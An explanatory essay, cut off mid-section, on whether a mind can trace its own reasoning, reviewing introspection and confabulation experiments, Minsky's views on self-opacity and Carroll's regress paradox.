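# Can a mind trace its own reasoning, and why did evolution leave human reasoning partly opaque?

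## What does it mean to trace reasoning, and what is the argument against full tracing?

Tracing a piece of reasoning means recovering the steps and causes that led to its conclusion. People attempt a small version of this whenever they answer "why did you do that?", and psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades over how much to trust such answers. Much of human reasoning appears opaque, meaning that the person doing it cannot inspect or report it. One proposed explanation is that no finite mind could track all of its own reasoning, and a mind that tried would be slower and easier to break, so evolution left people with partial access. The question also arises for artificial systems, though engineers can record what happens inside them.

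For example, a woman views two flats and rents the second. When a friend asks why, she says it was closer to work, which was worth the higher rent. She can add that she hardly cared about the kitchen, and perhaps that the commute mattered about twice as much to her as floor space. But she has no idea how a glance down a dim hallway made the first flat feel gloomy, why she thought of the commute before the street noise, or exactly when she made up her mind.

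Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested a case much like this one on two samples of Americans. Each participant made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical homes, described in a table by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. Stated and fitted weights agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two samples, where 1 is perfect agreement. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the weights (for example, by going by one decisive attribute or by counting every attribute they cared about equally). Only 35% and 36% described the whole method correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. So the renter's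 account of what mattered to her probably deserves more trust than her account of how she combined it, at least when the attributes are set out in a table, as they are not when people view real flats.

Her difficulty is mostly that she knows the result and several intermediate results, but not the process that produced them. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2018) discusses the psychologist Karl Lashley's provocative claim that "no activity of the mind is ever conscious". Dennett takes this to mean that people have access to the contents of their thoughts and the apparent order of those contents, but not to how the contents arise. He asks whether the reader has ever eaten a live frog. People answer "no" immediately and with full confidence, but they cannot observe how they reached that answer. Dennett guesses that they somehow register that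 they would remember such a thing, but he is clear that this is theorizing about oneself rather than observing.

The line between process and result is less sharp than Lashley's slogan suggests. A person who adds 47 and 38 in her head can report that 7 and 8 made 15 and that she carried the one. Each of those steps is a result, and together they form a usable trace of the sum, even though she cannot report how her brain got from 7 and 8 to 15.

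### Four things "traceable" can mean

In the weakest sense, reasoning is traceable if a record of it exists. Engineers usually mean something close to this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and cites Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. But a record has to be good enough to work back from. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, describes a software pipeline that approved the release of an AI system based on fourteen evidence records, though the field identifying the system was empty in all of them. The renter's brain certainly changed while she was choosing, but those changes amount to a record only if someone could reconstruct the steps from them.

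A second sense requires that the reasoner can consult the record. If the renter had chosen her flat inside a brain scanner, a laboratory would hold a partial record of how she chose, but she could not use it. A third sense requires that she can report the record. She might replay the viewing in her mind, notice the moment of unease in the hallway, and still find no words for it. A fourth sense requires that a listener can understand the report. A printout of every nerve signal in her head that afternoon would leave nothing out, but her friend could not learn from it why she took the flat.

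Suppose she had scored both flats in a spreadsheet and chosen the one with the higher total. She would then have all four kinds of traceability with almost no extra effort, which is one reason committees like score sheets. The spreadsheet still wouldn't show where the scores came from. Worse, if she had made up her mind at the viewing and then adjusted the scores to match, it would record a calculation that played no part in her decision.

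An explanation of that kind is plausible, meaning that it sounds right, without being faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives an explanation that does not match the real cause. Her friend can immediately judge whether her explanation is plausible, but needs evidence from outside the conversation to judge whether it is faithful. If she says that the commute decided it, one could offer her similar pairs of flats with the commutes swapped and see whether her choice changes with them.

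An account of one's own reasoning can also be faithful without introspection, in the strict sense of learning about one's own mind in a way that outsiders can't. Morris and colleagues paid other people to look through a participant's choices and guess the weights behind them. The guesses were fairly good, though worse than the participants' own reports, and only that difference is evidence of introspection.

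A faithful trace also doesn't show that the reasoning was good. The renter may have a perfect account of how they made a foolish choice. Azarang distinguishes traceability, which concerns how things relate, from justifiability, which concerns whether the evidence available at the time supported the decision.

### Level of description

All of this depends on the level at which one describes the reasoning. At the level of reasons and weights, a full account of a choice in the homes experiment is nine numbers and a rule for combining them. The next level down is the mechanisms by which a preference builds up over a second or two until one option wins. Psychologists have rival mathematical models of this build-up, and Morris and colleagues think it unlikely that people could tell by introspection which model describes their own choices. Individual nerve signals are at a lower level still. Artificial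 neural networks also have levels, from their activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) up to any reasons they give in words.

"Full tracing" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone names a level. A careful person with a notebook may be able to trace all the reasons behind a conclusion, but nobody can trace all the nerve signals. Arguments against full tracing are most convincing when they concern nerve signals, and it is easy to extend them to reasons without further argument.

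### The argument in six premises

The case against full tracing runs as follows.

1. People lack access to much of their own reasoning.
2. No finite reasoner could have access to all of its reasoning.
3. Tracking more of it would cost speed.
4. Tracking more of it would cost robustness: the mind would make more mistakes or break down more easily.
5. Natural selection therefore favoured partial access.
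6. Designers of artificial minds face the same limits.

The argument combines premises from several authors. This report cites none of them as defending all six, and an author who supplies one may well reject another.

Premise 1 is empirical. Its classic source, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), reviewed experiments and concluded that there may be "little or no direct introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". The homes experiment is evidence against the broad version of that claim, at least at the level of weights.

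Premise 2 is a logical claim, so no experiment on people could overturn it. If it is true, it is true of any finite system, because the tracking is itself activity that would need tracking. It is also weaker than it looks, since a mind with access to either 99% or 1% of its reasoning would satisfy it. If human access is closer to 1%, the explanation has to come from elsewhere, and premises 3 to 5 are meant to provide it.

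Premises 3 and 4 are empirical claims about costs, which could be large in one kind of system and trivial in another. Premise 5 is also empirical, but it is much harder to test because it concerns the distant past. Its "therefore" follows only if the costs exceeded the benefits and ancestral minds varied, in ways that offspring could inherit, in how much access they had to their own reasoning. Dennett makes a related claim when he writes that evolution designed colour vision to deliver useful information in a form that other circuits in the brain can readily use. Extending this claim from knowledge of the world to knowledge of one's own reasoning needs its own defence.

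Premise 6 is partly logical and partly empirical. Any logical part of premise 2 applies to machines automatically, but its claims about the resources tracing requires do not, because an engineer can copy a network's activations to a disk without making the network attend to them. Someone has to measure the resources that copying takes.

A reader can reject one premise and keep most of the others. If human opacity is a side effect of how brains happen to grow, premise 5 is false, but the first four are unaffected. If people turn out to have excellent access at every level that matters to them, premise 5 has little left to explain, but premise 2 still holds. Premise 5 could be true even if premises 3 and 4 are both false, since selection would not have built extra access that brought no benefit, however few resources it required. Premise 6 does not depend on premise 5, because engineers can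 run into a limit whether or not it shaped human evolution.

### Minsky's 1984 statement

Marvin Minsky, who directed the Artificial Intelligence laboratory at MIT, was an early champion of the idea that extra access to our own reasoning would bring no benefit. Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, finished in 1980, describes people who enter a worldwide computer network and work its programs through images and spells, with little idea of what the programs do underneath. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) took this as a realistic picture of how people run their own minds.

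Minsky gives the example of turning a corner on foot. People tip inwards before the turn, begin to fall, and catch themselves on the next step in a new direction. If they only took a longer step on one side, they would topple outwards. The turn requires simultaneous control of hundreds of muscles, bones and joints, but the conscious mind contributes only "Go that way!" Minsky thinks thought works the same way. The conscious parts of the mind pick names, as if from a menu, and other machinery does the rest, which is why people who have just solved a hard problem can only say that the answer came to them.

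He then argues that it could hardly be otherwise. A clear view of the brain's "trillion-wire networks" would not help their owner, since scientists had studied pieces of them under microscopes for years without arriving at a comprehensive theory of what they do. The 1984 printing in Vinge's book adds that having to see everything at once would be even more devastating, a line absent from Minsky's revised web version. In 1986 he went further and claimed that self-knowledge could be dangerous. His argument rests on the general principle that "no knowledge is of any use unless we have a use for it". Minds evolved to meet needs, and the conscious part specialises in using the other parts, which it can do without knowing how they work.

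This argument is persuasive against seeing the wiring, but it applies much less to the levels in between, and someone who wonders why she chose a flat is asking about those levels. Minsky partly concedes this. In the web version he adds that knowing how a thing works makes it easier to repair and to adapt to new purposes, and both versions describe a person with an injured leg who begins, for the first time, to form theories about walking. He also mentions biofeedback, in which a device makes the body's own signals visible or audible. Patients may learn to use an injured limb faster with it, so a little more access sometimes helps even when they don't come to understand their own circuits.

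In the second half of the afterword, Minsky makes a different argument, about translation. He suspects that the brain contains perhaps a hundred kinds of computer, each with its own way of representing things and no common code. Human languages are hard to translate because their words have too many meanings. The inner languages of small, specialised parts are hard to translate because they have so few meanings that two of them may have none in common. For example, a thermostat's signals may have no equivalent among a door lock's. Even if the mind kept a perfect record of what such a part had done, the conscious level could not read it.

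This explains well enough why two small parts could not explain themselves to each other. It is less convincing about a whole person, whose language is rich enough to describe both a thermostat and a door lock. Minsky grants that scientists who study walking had worked out partial theories from the body's signals, with the help of three centuries of mechanics and a century of control engineering. They needed a theory to interpret the signals, as well as the signals themselves. The obstacle is therefore a shortage of concepts, which people can sometimes overcome.

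The 1984 text hardly mentions speed. Minsky (2005) raises it, along with something close to robustness, in *Consciousness*, a draft chapter for his book *The Emotion Machine*. He remarks that a system with too many connections will suffer traffic jams, and that when one part of a mind probes another, the probing may change the other part's state and corrupt the evidence the first part was seeking. He adds that a brain cannot think about what it is thinking right now and can only review records of what it did a moment ago. Minsky makes these remarks as a designer and offers no measurements to support them. The point about delay also doesn't establish premise 2, since a late record could still be complete.

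In the afterword, Minsky expected that people would one day state their intentions through gestures and examples, and that programs would then write the actual programs, without users having to understand the details. He also thought this dangerous, because the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they expose themselves to accidents. They may find out too late that it has misread their goals. People can safely walk without understanding their spinal cords, which have no aims of their own, but Minsky was unwilling to assume that a program that chooses its own methods would be equally safe.

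## How much of their own reasoning can people report?

The argument that a mind can't fully trace its own reasoning starts from the claim that people lack access to much of it. To test this claim, researchers need to know what caused a judgement without relying on the person who made it. They usually change one detail of a situation for some participants but not others, see whether the two groups' answers differ, and then ask participants what influenced them. If the detail changed the answers and nobody mentions it, their explanations have left out a real cause.

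### Explanations that miss the cause

According to *Introspection* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists gave up introspection as a research method in the 1920s, once they accepted that scientific data should be public. Half a century later, Nisbett and Wilson provided experimental evidence for distrusting introspection.

In one study, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. The researchers had found the effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments. They weren't sure what caused it, but guessed that shoppers hold off on the first items they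 see and favour the later ones.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered some apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues of this kind doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. Some of them were surely right, since a doubled rate means that about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway.

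Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, is harder to explain away. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord even after persistent questioning. Some participants had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of these participants said the useless hint had helped and the moving cord had played no part.

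People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor rated the film no lower than others did, though 55% thought the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. People were more accurate about a badly focused projector, which most of them correctly said had made no difference.

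Nisbett and Wilson proposed that these explanations come from people's general theories about what causes what, not from observing their own minds. People cite sheerness rather than position on a table because sheerness is a sensible reason to like a pair of stockings. On this view, people will often be right about their reasons, but only because their theory happens to fit the case, and an outsider with the same theory should do equally well.

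Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. They gave women the application file of a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre and varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each detail had affected each judgement. Other women, the observers, never saw a file but said how such details would affect their judgements. For intelligence, the readers' average reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three judgements, the readers' reports correlated only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the true effects, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's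 guess.

They granted that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to, what they feel, what they plan and what has happened to them. But they claimed that people lack access to the processes that connect these mental contents, and mistake knowing the contents for knowing the processes. When they asked an acquaintance how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name, he said that he knew exactly how. He had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. But this doesn't explain how he had recalled his uncle's name.

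### What these experiments leave open

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their work. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A cue that doubles the frequency of an answer may still be a minor cause of it, so a student who credited his mother's detergent might have named a more important cause. They also conceded that people might do better if someone coached them, or interrupted them mid-judgement and told them to pay attention.

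A deeper problem with the design is that, in most of these studies, the researchers knew the effect of a detail only as a difference between groups. They could say that position influenced shoppers in general, but not whether it influenced a particular woman who picked the right-most pair, since a quarter of shoppers would have picked it by chance. Averages can also hide what individuals know. Each correlation in the job-application study compares average reports with average effects for just five details, so two readers who had opposite reactions and reported them correctly would cancel out. In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller complained that the original paper never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of its studies used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-application data and found clear evidence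 that readers had some access to their own reasoning.

Other critics accept the results but dispute what people should have been expected to know. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that position may have affected choices only indirectly. If a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and switches to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the last, she will end up on the right. She will also be correct to say that she compared their quality and didn't care about their position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that researchers have expected people to introspect the causes of a decision process, when the proper target is the process itself.

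This seems right about the stockings. It also shows that "trace" can mean either reporting the steps of one's reasoning or identifying its causes. Saying that position influenced the shopper means that she would probably have chosen differently if someone had rearranged the table. She couldn't learn that from even a complete memory of what went through her mind, only by comparing cases, as the researchers did. So a person can have excellent access to the steps of her reasoning and still not know some of its causes.

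The objection is weaker against Maier's experiment. The participants had themselves seen the cord swing only seconds earlier, and it was an obvious possible step toward the solution. Yet those who had seen both hints credited the wrong one.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues separated explanations from causes more dramatically in an experiment published in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. On some trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants spotted the swap at the time in only 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% even counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something. Otherwise, they explained why they preferred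 a face they had rejected moments earlier, sometimes pointing to features that the face they had chosen lacked. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Strangers' faces are easy to confuse, so in 2010 the group reported a version with jam and tea. Shoppers in a supermarket sampled two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then explained their choice while sampling what was presented as the same one again. The containers had a compartment at each end, so the experimenter could secretly switch the contents by turning them over. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

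In choice blindness experiments, people explain choices they never made, so their explanations can't be memories of their reasons for choosing. The experiments therefore show that people can give sincere, detailed reasons without access to any real process behind them, and that doing so feels like ordinary explaining. The researchers also found that these explanations were about as specific and confident as those people gave for their real choices, so a listener could not easily tell them apart.

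These results don't show that explanations of real choices are equally unfounded. Someone who remembers which face she chose may report her real reason, even if she sounds much like someone who has forgotten and made one up. It's also unclear why people miss a swap. Vogel, whose thesis at Lund University studies how people detect the false feedback and how they reason afterwards, notes that very little is known about the mechanisms.

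In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped the participant relive the moment of choosing and describe it in detail. With this help, participants detected the swap 80% of the time. The researchers concluded that people can gain access to their decisions, though they usually don't. But several minutes spent recalling a choice would also strengthen a person's memory of the face, and someone who remembers the face can notice the swap without knowing why she chose the original.

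The best-known examples of confabulation come from people whose surgeons had treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one such patient, known as P.S. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, which could not produce speech but could direct his left hand. From an array of pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga came to believe that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up a coherent story about whatever the person does.

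The case is valuable because the researchers knew the cause of P.S.'s behaviour and knew that his speaking hemisphere had no access to it. P.S. did not hesitate or say that he was guessing. His answer shows that a brain can fluently explain its own behaviour by observing what the body has done and finding a reason that fits. A handful of patients with long histories of epilepsy can show that such an interpreter is possible, but not how often people with intact brains rely on one to explain choices such as renting a flat. In an intact brain, the two hemispheres constantly exchange information, so the speaking hemisphere's explanation might be based on the real cause.

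### The evidence for access

Some earlier results fit poorly with Nisbett and Wilson's argument. In studies from the 1960s and 1970s, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers judged many cases and then said how much weight they had given each piece of information. Their stated weights usually at least somewhat resembled the weights they had actually used. Nisbett and Wilson replied that these people had learned in training how much each factor should count, so they could have stated the weights before judging any cases. They wrote that the proper test was whether people's reports were more accurate than such background knowledge alone would make them.

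The homes experiment by Morris and colleagues is the most thorough attempt at such a test so far. It was part of five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In two, people chose between homes, and in a third they chose between real films described by qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. To make the film choices matter, the researchers required each participant to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. In the other two, observers tried to work out other people's weights and methods from their choices.

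The models behind the comparison are fairly simple. In the textbook method, a person gives each of the nine attributes a weight *w* and each home a score *x* on each attribute, and picks the home with the higher total:

*value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉*

If homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, a 2,000-square-foot home would score 0.5 for size. But people take shortcuts. Some consider only one attribute, and some select a few and count them equally. Some ignore how much the homes differ, so that a home gets 1 for being larger than the other and 0 for being smaller. Three ways of weighting and two ways of scoring make six possible methods, so a guess had a one-in-six chance of being right.

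Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the textbook method, but according to the models, only 40% of participants did. This may explain why some earlier studies found that people had little insight into their own decisions. If a woman decides by location alone and says so, researchers who assume she weighed all nine attributes may well wrongly conclude that her report is inaccurate.

Participants reported their weights less accurately when choosing films than when choosing homes. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.57 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes. They were somewhat better at naming their whole method for choosing films, which 47% got right, compared with 35% and 36% for homes. But in all three studies, most people misdescribed some part of how they had turned their preferences into choices.

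The high correlations for homes are also partly due to people who relied on a single attribute. About half the participants in those studies did so, and they could get a perfect correlation by naming that attribute. Morris and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without them. The averages fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, so people who used several attributes still had a good idea of how much each one counted.

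The researchers gave accuracy bonuses only to the observers, but the observers' average correlation was still 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Participants were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the correct method. These results meet Nisbett and Wilson's own standard for awareness.

Few specialists predicted this result. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who expected an average correlation of 0.44 between stated and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, predicting 0.32 on average. However, the experts' prediction for naming the whole method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

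### How far the homes experiment reaches

The biggest limitation is the setting. The table named every attribute in advance, so nothing like a dim hallway could influence anyone unnoticed. Participants made the same kind of choice 100 times, with a compulsory seven-second wait before each one. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no such warning, and a position effect would not have shown up in the homes experiment because its computer program shuffled the order. The two sets of results are compatible, since people may know how they weigh the things they consciously compare and still be unaware of other influences.

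It is also unclear whether participants learned their weights by introspection. A woman who has always hated small homes could report a high weight on size without noticing anything about the choices she had just made. Observers don't have that knowledge, so beating them doesn't prove introspection. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and offer some evidence against it. Observers who resembled a participant in age and other demographics guessed no better than those who didn't, and participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. The first finding is rather weak evidence, since two people of the same age and background can easily want different things in a home. A more direct check, which Nisbett and Wilson suggested for stockbrokers, would be to ask people for their weights before they see any cases and find out whether their later reports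 are better. Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards. They propose another test, in which researchers would influence people's choices with subtle visual cues whose effects those people couldn't predict, then see whether they can report the change.

Here too, accuracy varied widely between participants. Some described their choices almost perfectly and others did worse than chance. The researchers measured traits including reasoning ability, performance on an attention test and how introspective people considered themselves, but none reliably predicted accuracy.

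No independent replication seems to have appeared yet, though other researchers have adapted the design to language models. Some separate evidence suggests that introspective access goes further than psychologists assumed. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, a conference presentation, studied errors of perception, which almost everyone considers closed to introspection. In one experiment, people briefly saw between 11 and 100 dots and estimated the number. They tended to guess too low, but when asked which way they had erred, they correctly said that they had underestimated. In two others, on a size illusion and on judging where a moving fish had vanished, people could tell to some extent, trial by trial, which way they had erred. Someone might know from experience that she underestimates crowds, but such general knowledge doesn't easily explain success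 on individual trials. Still, people can know the direction of an error without knowing what produced it.

### Which thoughts leave something to report

People seem unaware of their own reasoning in some experiments and describe it well in others. Ericsson and Simon's theory in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) accounts for much of this difference. Under this theory, people can report what they attended to if it is still in short-term memory, or if they stored it and can retrieve it. If asked about anything else, they would have to infer the answer.

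When a person multiplies 17 by 45 in her head, her short-term memory holds in turn the two numbers, the 3 carried while multiplying 45 by 7, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765. She can say all of these aloud as she goes. But when she adds 3 and 4, she retrieves 7 from long-term memory, with no intermediate step to report. On this account, the shortest steps people can report last a second or two. Recognising a face may take as little as a twentieth of a second, and only the result reaches short-term memory.

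People soon forget much of the reasoning they are aware of. Short-term memory holds perhaps four familiar items at a time, and Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new item for later takes eight to ten seconds of processing. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a puzzle can therefore report thoughts that she could not recall an hour later. But people tend to fall silent when the puzzle gets hard, so the record has gaps where an outsider would most like to know what they were thinking.

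Practice also hides steps in people's reasoning. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a computer program that has been compiled, or translated in advance into instructions the machine can run directly. The compiled version typically runs about ten times faster, but its intermediate results are no longer available. In a 1930s experiment, people solved a long series of anagrams that were all scrambled in the same simple way, and they used the pattern without noticing it. They did notice the pattern when the scrambling was more complicated and the solutions took more work. A beginner may therefore be able to explain a skill more fully than an expert.

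The theory also has implications for how researchers should question people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone solved a puzzle by first working towards an intermediate goal. If asked "Did you use that goal?", she may say yes just because it sounds sensible. If she mentions the goal unprompted while describing her attempt, that is much stronger evidence that she remembers pursuing it. Broad questions, such as "How did you do these tasks?" after a long series of trials, encourage people to theorise. Ericsson and Simon expected thinking aloud to slow people down slightly without changing how they reasoned, but thought that asking for explanations could change their reasoning.

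They reread Maier's results in this light. People who said the pendulum solution came to them in a single step didn't remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. Perhaps the swinging cord led some people to the answer so directly that they didn't remember the connection long enough to report it. Sudden insights may often be like this. In a 1937 study of block puzzles, people thinking aloud occasionally had flashes of insight, but the recordings always showed the steps that led up to them. If the researcher had relied on what people remembered afterwards, she might have concluded that the ideas came from nowhere.

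Ericsson and Simon disagree with Nisbett and Wilson less than their reputations suggest. Both pairs think that people are guessing from general knowledge when they answer questions about influences they didn't notice. They disagree about how much the steps people do notice reveal about the underlying process. One professor solved Maier's problem after picturing monkeys swinging from trees. For Nisbett and Wilson, that image was just another product of a hidden process. Ericsson and Simon would regard a sequence of such products as indirect evidence of the process, as a sequence of chess moves is evidence of a plan. Their view is more useful for questions about people's reasons, which are most of the questions people ask each other about their thinking.

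### Opacity as inattention

If people can report only what they attend to, some of their reasoning may be opaque merely because they were attending to something else. Adam Morris, who led the homes experiment, develops this idea in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025). The paper starts from a famous experiment in which people concentrating on one part of a visual scene fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through it, though anyone who looks for the gorilla sees it at once. Morris calls the corresponding failure to notice one's own thoughts internal inattentional blindness.

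Morris gives the example of a person estimating how common homicides are. She tries to think of examples and bases her estimate on how easily they come to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, and people who use it generally don't realise that they do. Morris suggests that the feeling of ease might be like the gorilla, which people can notice if they attend to it. He doesn't extend the idea to every process below that level, and the process that retrieves an example from memory may remain hidden however hard she concentrates.

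Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, later wrote that people have no direct access to their unconscious processes "no matter how hard we try", and he linked this to the way minds evolved. If Morris is right about even some of these processes, people can access those but rarely do. An evolutionary account would then have to explain why people usually direct their attention outwards rather than why their brains lack the necessary connections, which may be easier.

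The evidence so far is thin, as Morris admits, and much of it comes from therapy and meditation. Cognitive behavioural therapists teach patients to notice "automatic thoughts" that precede their bad moods. Aaron Beck, who founded the approach, reported that patients were only dimly aware of these thoughts until he directed their attention to them. But a patient who has spent weeks with a therapist has also learned a theory about what causes moods. She may be applying that theory to herself, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects applied theirs, and neither she nor the therapist could easily tell whether she is doing so.

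The homes experiment is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't test it. Participants were told to attend to their choices and were accurate, but there was no comparison group without those instructions. A simple next step would be to randomly assign people to receive the instructions or to train their inward attention. It is also unclear whether inattention keeps thoughts from becoming conscious. People who miss the gorilla may see it and immediately forget it, and the same could be true of their thoughts. Morris thinks his proposal holds either way, but the difference matters for tracing reasoning because asking sooner could catch a thought that was briefly conscious but not one that never became conscious.

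### Sorting reasoning by how reportable it is

These findings suggest a rough order, from reasoning that people can describe well to reasoning that they can't describe at all.

| Kind of reasoning | What people can usually report | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Slow work in several steps, such as long multiplication or an unfamiliar puzzle | The intermediate results and their order, if someone asks promptly | How each result came to mind |
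| Choices between options with clearly listed features | Roughly how much each feature counted | Often, the rule for combining them |
| Quick judgements of a person or a text | The judgement, and reasons that sound right | Which details actually affected it |
| Practised skills, recognition and recall | The result | The steps, if there were any |
| Choices swayed by order, position or a passing hint | The features they compared | The influence itself, which they often deny |
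| Retrieval mechanisms and nerve signals | Nothing | Everything |

Confidence and timing don't fit neatly into any row, because they concern a decision as a whole. Reyes and Sackur note in *Introspection during short-term memory scanning* that researchers have long accepted that people can report how sure they are of an answer and how long it took them, but have regarded the underlying processes as inaccessible. So a person can know that she decided quickly and with little confidence without knowing what led to her choice.

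Reasoning can also move between rows. A learner driver may recite each step of changing gear, but a year later she can't say what her left foot does. Writing down a comparison that a person used to make mentally moves it the other way, and if Morris is right, training might do the same.

It is hardest to tell how well people can report the reasons for their quick judgements. Nisbett and Wilson's readers were poor at saying what made them like a job applicant, but the researchers compared averages and had not asked the readers to observe themselves. Most of the reasons people want from each other are for judgements of this kind, such as why they trusted a colleague, disliked a candidate, or felt at home in one flat and not in another. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to social choices, in which people sometimes have a motive to remain ignorant of their own biases.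 Repeating their experiment with real viewings, with a bright hallway for some visitors and a dim one for others, would come much closer to answering the renter's question.

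## Could any finite reasoner track all of its reasoning?

Better experiments may show that people can report more of their reasoning than psychologists have assumed. But if premise 2 of the argument is right, no training could give any finite reasoner access to all of its reasoning.

Two arguments seem to support this premise. They are easy to confuse because both lead to an infinite regress, a series in which every item requires another. The first is about justification. If a reasoner had to approve each step before taking it, the approval would also be a step and would need its own approval. The second is about recording. Recording a step is itself an activity, so a complete record would have to include it, and adding it would be another activity to record. Some regresses are harmless, such as the series of whole numbers, in which every number has a successor. A regress is a problem if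 the reasoner has to finish the series before it can do anything, or if each new item takes time or memory that the reasoner doesn't have.

### Achilles and his notebook

The best-known version of the justification regress is a comic dialogue from 1895, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down two statements from Euclid and the conclusion that follows from them:

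- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not that Z must be true if they are, and he challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook, but he could still doubt whether A, B and C together lead to Z. So Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then he needs E. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles is still writing and the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

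According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a paradox he published the year before. The dialogue is now a classic text in the philosophy of logic.

The usual reply is that Achilles went wrong by writing down C as an extra premise, when he needed a rule of inference to get from A and B to Z. *Carroll's Paradox*, on the website Platonic Realms, concludes that a system of logic needs explicit rules as well as axioms. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle went further in his 1946 lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He imagined a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher supplies the missing link, and the pupil recites it but still can't see. Ryle concludes that the pupil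 lacks an ability, so no further fact will help him. Someone who knows a rule of inference can move from some accepted statements to others, and people could do this before Aristotle wrote any of the rules down.

This stops the regress, but it doesn't give Achilles what he wanted. If the Tortoise asks why he should obey the rule, any answer will be another statement to write in the notebook. At some point the Tortoise has to draw a conclusion without first accepting another statement that permits it.

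### A thought before every thought

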